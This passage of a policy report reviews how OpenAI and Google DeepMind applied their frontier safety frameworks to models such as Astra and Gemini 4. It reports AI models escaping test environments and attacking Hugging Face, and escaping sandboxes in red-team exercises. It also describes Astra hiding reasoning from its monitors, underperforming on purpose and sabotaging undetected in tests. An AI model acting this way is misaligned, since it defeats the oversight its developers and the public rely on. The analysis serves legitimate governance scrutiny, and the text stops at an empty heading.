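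When OpenAI could not rule out High cyber ability, it assumed the model had it, but when it could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, it assumed the model lacked it. The second assumption spared the company a report it was not ready to write. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If OpenAI faced the same pressure, that would be a good reason to have an outsider check its finding on autonomy.

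### What California and OpenAI did next

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI may also have broken a new California law, which requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI was confident that it had complied. In February the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

California's known actions since then concern a different event. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in a formal investigation of that attack.

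California sued OpenAI in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses unfair competition and public nuisance laws to accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. These accusations are similar in principle to the Midas Project's complaint, but by early December there was no public sign that the state had acted on the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

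OpenAI was still using the same text for the rule seven months after calling its wording ambiguous. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly operated on their own for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family that OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity. If Johnston was right about its autonomy, GPT-5.6 Sol needed safeguards against misalignment even under OpenAI's own reading of the rule.

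## OpenAI's Astra (August to November 2026): a finding of Critical capability and a pause

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its April 2025 framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

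The company had paused some of its work over the summer for two separate reasons. One was the July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, in which Astra took no part. The other was the first evidence about Astra, which came in early August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Suspended staff access to a long-running model, then restored part of it | New kinds of failure during internal use |
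| July and August | Stopped some research runs, then paused some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical capability |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and promised to revise its framework | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New requirements were in place |
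| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

### From doubt to a finding

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability.

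OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules called for isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection of the model's weights. Monitors would read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert a security team to anything risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview in April had limited customers' access rather than the pace of development.

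By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and wrote much less text to do it. It also found two flaws that the software's makers did not know about and used them in an attack.

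Experts then led tests against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a series of exploits that let it run commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These attacks on real software are impressive, but the part of the threshold about exploiting unknown flaws requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few. The company also paraphrased the threshold loosely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, telling reporters that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention", which is stricter, since a person might choose the targets and leave the model to do the rest. Still, any looseness was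 cautious because it put Astra in the more dangerous category. OpenAI was also more definite about Astra than it had been about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated those models as High because it could not rule High out, but by September it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

### The rule to halt development

OpenAI paused only some of its development work. It said that on 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new security rules and could go ahead, but staff had to move a significant number of other jobs to more secure systems first. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

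OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while development continues. Axios described a weaker requirement in August, reporting that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards in place.

Whether OpenAI broke its rule on halting depends partly on when the rule began to apply. The rule covers models that have reached the Critical threshold, and the framework has no clause that treats a model as having reached it when there is doubt. On that reading, OpenAI was not required to halt before the finding on 1 September. A separate section of the framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI began adding these on 7 August.

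But OpenAI announced the finding in the same post in which it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the halt never took effect. Any company with such a rule could avoid a halt by delaying the formal finding until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to wait, because it was still testing the model, and it took real precautions in the meantime. But the rule is weak because it gives a company more freedom while it is still unsure whether its model has Critical capability than after it has decided.

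It is also unclear what would count as a Critical standard. The framework has a long appendix of possible safeguards, ways to test them, and security controls for High models, but nothing comparable for Critical models. The closest thing OpenAI has published is a short passage in its 1 September post, which requires safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. Safeguards must also quickly detect and contain any seriously harmful action the model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI gave no test result that would show it had met these goals.

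OpenAI probably had a more detailed specification internally. It restarted the large training run only after "new safety and security requirements" were in place, so it must have written those requirements by 28 August. It has not said who wrote or approved them, or whether they were the Critical standard. OpenAI could have satisfied the rule by late August if an internal document is enough, but if the rule requires something as full as the published appendix for High models, OpenAI has not shown publicly that it has written it.

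In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, though it did not commit to doing so. Updating it would have avoided most of this uncertainty, and OpenAI had sixteen months to do it.

### Effects of the attack and of the finding

Most of the lost training time came from the attack on Hugging Face. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI later confirmed that this pause followed the attack and included some of Astra's training.

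The timing of a conference talk supports that account. In the week of 7 August, before OpenAI published its finding, staff member Michael Dalton told the Black Hat cybersecurity conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The finding about Astra had narrower effects on research. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and on other models for cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

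The finding had more influence on the product. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, strengthened the protections against misuse, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. It has not published the original release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. The two causes overlap, because the controls that OpenAI began building after the attack helped secure the work on Astra.

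Press coverage tended to merge the two events. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the attack in its headline, but its summary attributes the rewrite to Astra nearing the threshold. OpenAI cited both, along with rapid progress in its research, as reasons for its new approach. Chief executive Sam Altman raised another concern, telling a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

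Anthropic responded in the same article that its own safety guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

A smaller incident earlier in the summer had already shown a limit of testing before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model trained for long tasks, which a limited number of staff had been using. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures, so a Capabilities Report based on those tests would not have covered them either. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then let some staff use the model again.

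### Evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the framework's test for release. Neither the 1 September post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, mentions the Safety Advisory Group, a Capabilities Report or a Safeguards Report. There is no public sign of a separate Safeguards Report. OpenAI referred readers to the system card for details, as it had for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. The cards for those two earlier models included summaries of their Safeguards Reports.

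Refusals of misuse clearly improved. When users tried to get forbidden cyber help with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still did not refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI also used classifiers, looked for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, and trained Astra to refuse more from accounts it considered risky. But the company has not published how often an attacker would get past all these safeguards together, which would be more useful than the refusal rate for judging whether they were sufficient.

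OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, while it was still carrying out a new round of red-teaming. Two days later, it reported that it had run new automated attacks to check the improvements. The results may well have been reassuring, but OpenAI announced its conclusion before completing all the planned tests.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm without being asked. One experiment recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a hacking test. Staff chose the hardest tasks from that test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the trials. Astra never tried to reach them, and it solved some of the tasks honestly.

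In another experiment, an automatic reviewer refused to approve an action the model tried to take. The model could then stop, look for a safer method, try something similar, or exploit a badly configured system to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

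These results are encouraging, particularly the first, because it comes from a test for a failure that had already happened. They are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but OpenAI had switched those safeguards off for testing.

Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that Astra had mostly done this when instructed to, and that it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

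That distinction matters, but the April 2025 framework also treats the ability itself as significant. If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, one possible response under the framework is to require a safeguards case that holds up despite that ability. The framework's examples of good evidence include showing that monitors reliably catch an agent that is trying to cause harm, and Astra's monitors sometimes failed a test of this kind. OpenAI could still argue that Astra was unlikely to try to cause harm, and it described alignment as its main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. The case for release therefore depended heavily on tests of Astra's behavior, which are harder to trust when a model can hide deliberate underperformance.

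OpenAI was at least open about this problem and treated misaligned action as a danger in both internal and public use. In February it had excused itself from a misalignment report on GPT-5.3-Codex because the model supposedly lacked long-range autonomy, but it did not use that argument for Astra.

By 22 September OpenAI had also revised several parts of the system card. It had removed a chart from the section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it, because the chart caused confusion. It had also clarified that it measured only the metagaming that appears in the written chain of thought. These corrections are welcome, but they mean that the current card differs from the one that accompanied the release.

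### Who got the strongest cyber functions

OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and planned to extend that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The exploit-building scores OpenAI published came from a version with this level of access, so they overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model.

Everyone else got a version with more restrictions. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own apps, the user could review a flagged action and might then continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

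The Critical finding changed the conditions of release more than the High finding for GPT-5.3-Codex had, but most of the public still got Astra within two days. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing flaws in their own systems.

### The September pause and safety cases for training

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was slightly shorter than the summer pause but also covered testing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the announcement on 29 September in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

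Around the same time, news outlets reported that OpenAI had held back a new model. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* describes the release as cancelled, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* as halted. Either would have affected a release more drastically than anything that followed from the Critical finding on Astra. But OpenAI attributed the September pause to a failure to contain a model, which the capability thresholds do not measure.

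On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for making a written safety argument before it starts or continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A model may develop unexpected behaviour each time it becomes more capable, which makes it hard to argue in advance that training will be safe.

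卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", which the team must answer. The case then goes to several senior managers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the training run.

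Other rules apply after training starts. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Staff should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run in case they discover a new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw. The managers responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI should also be able to trace any use of a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

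This procedure is better than the one for releases. Each senior reviewer of a training run gets a veto, which the Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases. The dissent report gives someone the job of disagreeing, which should make it harder for a team to produce a document that only justifies what it already wanted to do. OpenAI would also have to make its argument before the training continues, when the argument can still affect how staff carry out the work.

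Under the guidelines, everyone with a veto is an OpenAI manager, and most of them have an interest in the training going ahead. The board's Safety and Security Committee has access to the safety cases but no veto. OpenAI described the guidelines as recommendations that it had begun to put into practice and expected to change. It proposed publishing the results of investigations into serious misalignment, but outsiders would also need the safety cases for ordinary runs to judge whether the vetoes were working.

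### Reviews from research to release

OpenAI spent October strengthening the systems in which it trains and tests its models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for this work and how the company had its own strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The exercise was meant to find such weaknesses, but the results also show why a written claim that a model is contained needs continual testing.

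On 18 November OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. During research it relies mainly on containment. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, then monitors it closely. For outside users it adds protection against misuse. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. These safeguards correct a weakness in the April 2025 framework, which concentrated on deployment even though the Hugging Face attack and the September incident both involved models in research.

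The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, OpenAI built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system covers all research work that runs a model and stops the output if the system itself breaks down.

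The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, so they are only part of the response time. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. For a model that can break into computers, this delay of up to an hour could matter more than the speed of the shutdown.

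Wallstreetcn, which published 卜's article, had reported on 23 September that OpenAI would also let outside organisations assess safety while it was still training and developing models. Assessors who are present during training may notice failures that a test of the finished model would miss. How much the public learns will depend on what the assessors can publish, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed.

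### A framework still to come

By early December there was no public sign of a new version of the Preparedness Framework, more than three months after OpenAI had promised to revise it. The governance document of May 2026 did not replace it, because OpenAI (2026) described the framework at the time as still the foundation of its approach. In late September OpenAI was working on a framework for the new training practices. Much of what it now does to control its models is therefore based on blog posts and internal requirements, which it can change without the Safety Advisory Group review required for changes to the Preparedness Framework.

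OpenAI has meanwhile proposed industry-wide rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before building anything more capable. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, a property that had worsened in Astra. It has not proposed where to set that threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

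## Google DeepMind's governance reviews and the Gemini models

In February 2025 Google DeepMind adopted a rule that a model reaching a Critical Capability Level, the company's name for a capability threshold, can go on general release only after a governance body has approved its safety case. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's framework, which lets the leadership release a model against the advice of the group that reviewed it. The public has seen little of how Google DeepMind applies the rule, because Google found that its main Gemini releases of 2025 had not reached any of these levels.

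### The February 2025 procedure

In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to work out its response to a dangerous model only after the model triggered a warning. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced this plan with a fixed order of steps. Staff first run "early warning evaluations", which test whether a model is approaching a critical level of capability. An alert threshold is meant to flag models that might reach that level before the next round of testing.

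If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. If it has reached a critical level for misuse, they build safeguards and write a safety case, testing and revising both as they go. Google makes the model generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case and finds it adequate. Staff keep updating the safety case after release.

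If a model could help a poorly funded group cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, staff might train it to refuse requests for such help. If testers then got past the refusals in a day, staff could add a filter and rewrite the safety case around the new results. Writing the safety case while building the safeguards gives staff a chance to notice a gap while they can still fix it. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers tend to begin a safety case when the model is already finished.

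Google DeepMind previously used a looser process for some thresholds, but in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) it said it now believed all critical capabilities warranted the full process.

Version 2.0 gives three examples of governance bodies that would review response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It does not specify which of them would review a safety case, who sits on the councils, or how they decide.

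The procedure gives the reviewers a veto, but if the executives responsible for launching Gemini also control the council, the review adds paperwork without changing their decision.

In this version, the veto also applied only to "general availability", so it did not cover previews, limited releases or use inside the company. If Google lacked adequate protections for a model, the response plan "may involve" putting release or further development on hold, which allowed a pause but did not require one.

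### September 2025: deciding which risks are acceptable

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (22 September 2025) extended the review to all external releases of models at a critical level. For models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research, the review also covered large-scale use by Google's own staff. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a company is likely to build such a model into its own development work, where the model could cause harm by acting without direction.

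Google also set out when it would accept a risk. A model below every critical level passes automatically. A model at a critical level for misuse passes if its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and its weights are secure enough. The safeguards condition applies only to external release, so Google can keep developing such a model before those safeguards are ready.

Staff can consider how well the safeguards work, how large the release will be, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies have released when judging whether the risk is low enough. If a similarly capable model with few protections is already public, Google considers the risk added by its own release probably low. Unlike OpenAI's clause on careless competitors, Google's framework does not require the company to announce this or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

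The security levels are similarly flexible. Google recommends one for each threshold but can accept a lower one if comparable models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Flynn and colleagues described the new threshold definitions as sharper. The new definitions concentrate on severe harm, but Google removed the only numbers in the old definitions.

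| Danger | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Significant help to a poorly resourced attacker, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Help to attackers with low to medium resources, causing additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | Cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
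| Faster AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |

Expected harm is closer to what people care about than the cost of an attack, but it is harder to measure. Besides estimating whether a model makes an attack ten times cheaper, a tester must guess how many people would attempt the attack, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google also dropped a separate threshold for automating cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, and added an exploratory one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

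Version 3.0 dropped the names of the three councils and the passage about putting work on hold. An unacceptable risk still blocks an external release, but the framework no longer states plainly that Google might stop developing a model. The security condition could have that effect.

### Version 3.1 and the Tracked Capability Levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, added a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, at which a model could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. A model at this level needs a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with safeguards in place. A governance body must accept that risk before an external release. Only models at the critical level need a safety case.

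One tracked level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

A GovAI researcher's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels because Google will start managing some risks before they become severe. It also points out that the tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not distinguish in practice. A reader could not tell whether Google would need a safety case for a model that could help someone kill fifty people in a chemical attack.

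The two earlier versions of Google's framework used almost the same definition as the stealth level for a critical level, but version 3.0 called that level illustrative and set no rules for accepting the risk. The ability now has a lower rank, but Google must reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. It can also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

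The earlier versions had a second level for models that might undermine human control even while someone monitored their written reasoning, but version 3.1 has no equivalent. The omission is unfortunate because OpenAI found a few months later that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage in tests without its monitors noticing.

Several smaller changes in version 3.1 affect how strict the procedure is:

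| Rule | September 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for accepting a risk | Introduced by "for example" | Stated as conditions | Tighter |
| Internal use needing review | Large-scale use | High-risk use, such as automating AI research or building security systems | Depends on the use |
| Testing a new version of a model | If its abilities have materially increased | Only if the increase could also undermine the earlier argument for safety | Looser |
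| After an alert, if the model is still far from the critical level | More testing | Google may move the alert threshold | Looser |
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework | Looser |

Moving an alert threshold is reasonable if models reached the old one too early. But Google can move it after seeing a model's results and does not promise to announce the change, so outsiders may not learn that a later model would have reached the original threshold.

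Google also added an exception for low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. Google may skip the full capability assessment for these releases if the governance body assumes the model has reached a threshold and accepts the remaining risk. The exception is a sensible way to let outside experts test a model early, and these releases still require approval, as well as a safety case if the model has reached a critical level.

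### Who approves a release, and what outsiders learn

Version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google writes that it has clearly allocated responsibility for risks across the organisation, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and ways to escalate a problem. It names no council, committee or officer. Elsewhere in the document, Google calls the approver "the appropriate governance function".

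The GovAI commentary calls the section thin. Readers cannot learn from it who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google partly answered the first question in February 2025 by naming the councils, so the newer version gives readers less information about who reviews a model than the older one did.

The framework requires staff to prepare a written residual risk assessment and, at a critical level, a safety case. They must send material updates to the safety case back to the reviewers. Google does not promise to record the reviewers' reasons or any dissent. It apparently keeps some account of its own compliance, since it lists a "record of adherence to the framework" as one possible source for its yearly review.

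Google "aims" to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may tell them about the model, its test results and the planned safeguards, subject to confidentiality. It may also consider telling other organisations. Google does not promise in the framework to publish safety cases, governance decisions or test results.

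Google does publish reports. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind directs readers to safety reports for its mitigation plans and the "full results" of its evaluations, and to model cards for summaries.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and made the model available to users of its free app within days. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, but didn't publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities until it released a fuller version at the end of the month.

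In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google wrote that model cards were meant to give essential information and that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models. It would not publish the report on the 2.5 series until those models were generally available, which they were in June.

Google found that the model had reached no critical level but had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. The company responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The model did not need a safety case, and the alert did not delay its release.

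In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, organised the letter. Companies at the summit had promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British AI Security Institute.

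Google had a reasonable defence under the wording of the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for publishing test results and allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. But the critics had the better argument about the commitments' purpose, because for about five weeks people could use the model without knowing what Google's tests for dangerous abilities had found. Labelling the model experimental did not make it less available to people who wanted to misuse it.

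Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, required approval of a safety case only before general availability. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a critical capability level, Google could have argued that a public preview did not yet need the governance body's approval. Version 3.0 closed this gap by covering external releases in general.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: an early warning about weapons

On 1 August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports strong results in coding, science, knowledge and reasoning. Google also found that the model's knowledge of some stages of making CBRN weapons was sufficient to reach the alert threshold for that danger.

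Google did not treat the model as having reached the critical level. Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July had faced similar doubts about biology and applied the higher category's protections as a precaution. Google's framework did not say that doubt should count as reaching a threshold, but it did require a response plan, which councils such as the three it named were supposed to approve. Google has not published that plan or said which council approved it.

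At first, only subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use Deep Think. The model needs a lot of computing power for each answer, which would be enough to explain the limit, and there is no sign that the warning was the reason.

Seven weeks later, Google rewrote its definition of the critical level for CBRN weapons. The old definition concerned significant help to a poorly resourced attacker, and the new one requires severe additional expected harm. This may have made the threshold harder to reach, just after a model had come close to it. But the new definition also includes attackers with medium resources, and Google rewrote its other thresholds in the same way, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Google wanted to avoid concluding that a model had reached the threshold.

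### Gemini 3 Pro: a separate report

Google's disclosure improved with its next major model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the month of the model's release, so readers no longer had to wait for the technical report on a whole family of models to see the evidence on dangerous abilities. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory assessment of misalignment.

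Google again found that the model had not reached a critical level, though it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. As a result, the framework again required no safety case, and Google released the model to the public as normal.

A separate report makes such a finding easier to challenge, because outsiders can compare the tests with the conclusion. But they still see only Google's account of the evidence. If an internal reviewer thought the model was too close to a threshold, Google would not have to say so in the report.

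In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper that tests models for stealth and situational awareness and shows how low scores could support an argument that a model is unable to scheme against its developers. The paper is the closest thing to a public example of the safety case that Google's procedure calls for, and Google refers readers to it in both later versions of the framework. It shows that the company can make such an argument in public, but the argument is that models lack a dangerous ability. A safety case for a model at a critical level would have to argue that the safeguards work, which is harder.

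### Gemini 4: a staged release

Google restricted a release much more clearly with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company at first withheld the model from the public to keep hackers from misusing it, and gave it to vetted cybersecurity experts.

Vetted defenders got access to Gemini 4 Argon through the Fairwind Program. They used the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

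On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Defenders therefore had a head start of 13 days. That is enough time to find and fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back Claude Mythos Preview with no plan to release it to everyone.

The restriction fits Google's framework better than the one on Mythos Preview fitted Anthropic's policy. Google had a threshold for cyberattacks, and its reviewers can consider the size of a release. The framework also lists identity checks on users as a possible safeguard. A governance body could therefore accept the risk of giving an unguarded model to vetted defenders but not to the public.

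Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, after the defenders first received the model. It is much broader than a model card. It covers safeguards including training, interventions while the model answers, monitoring of accounts after launch, controls on the model's own actions, and the Fairwind Program. It also has sections on outside testing for each type of misuse, and on whether the model might recognise a CBRN test and deliberately do badly on it.

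Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. That would put Argon below the critical level for accelerating research, which requires substantially faster progress overall. For this threshold, Google can use evidence about its own progress as well as test scores. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does, whereas attackers may put more effort into misusing a model than testers do.

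The report's assessment against the critical level takes up about eleven pages for harmful manipulation, five for CBRN weapons and only two for cyberattacks, although hackers were the reason for the staged release. Some of the difference in length may come from leaving out details that would help attackers. Further sections cover outside cyber tests and resistance to jailbreaks.

The sections on misuse contain most of the material for a safety case: the threats, the test results, the safeguards and attempts to break them. None of their headings refers to a safety case or a governance body's decision. The report's assessment of the risk of losing control of the model is closer to a safety case because it has a section on the key assumptions behind the conclusion. Stating these assumptions lets readers check later whether they still hold.

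They may need to check soon, because Google quickly followed with a stronger model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model on 28 October and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Google made it available to the same broad groups of users on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

The amount of new assessment Carbon needed depends on whether it counts as a new model or a version of Argon. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon was a version of Argon, version 3.1 of the framework required a full new assessment only if Carbon's added abilities could materially undermine the earlier argument for safety. Google itself decides whether Carbon is a new model and whether its added abilities meet that threshold.

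### Google's case for secrecy

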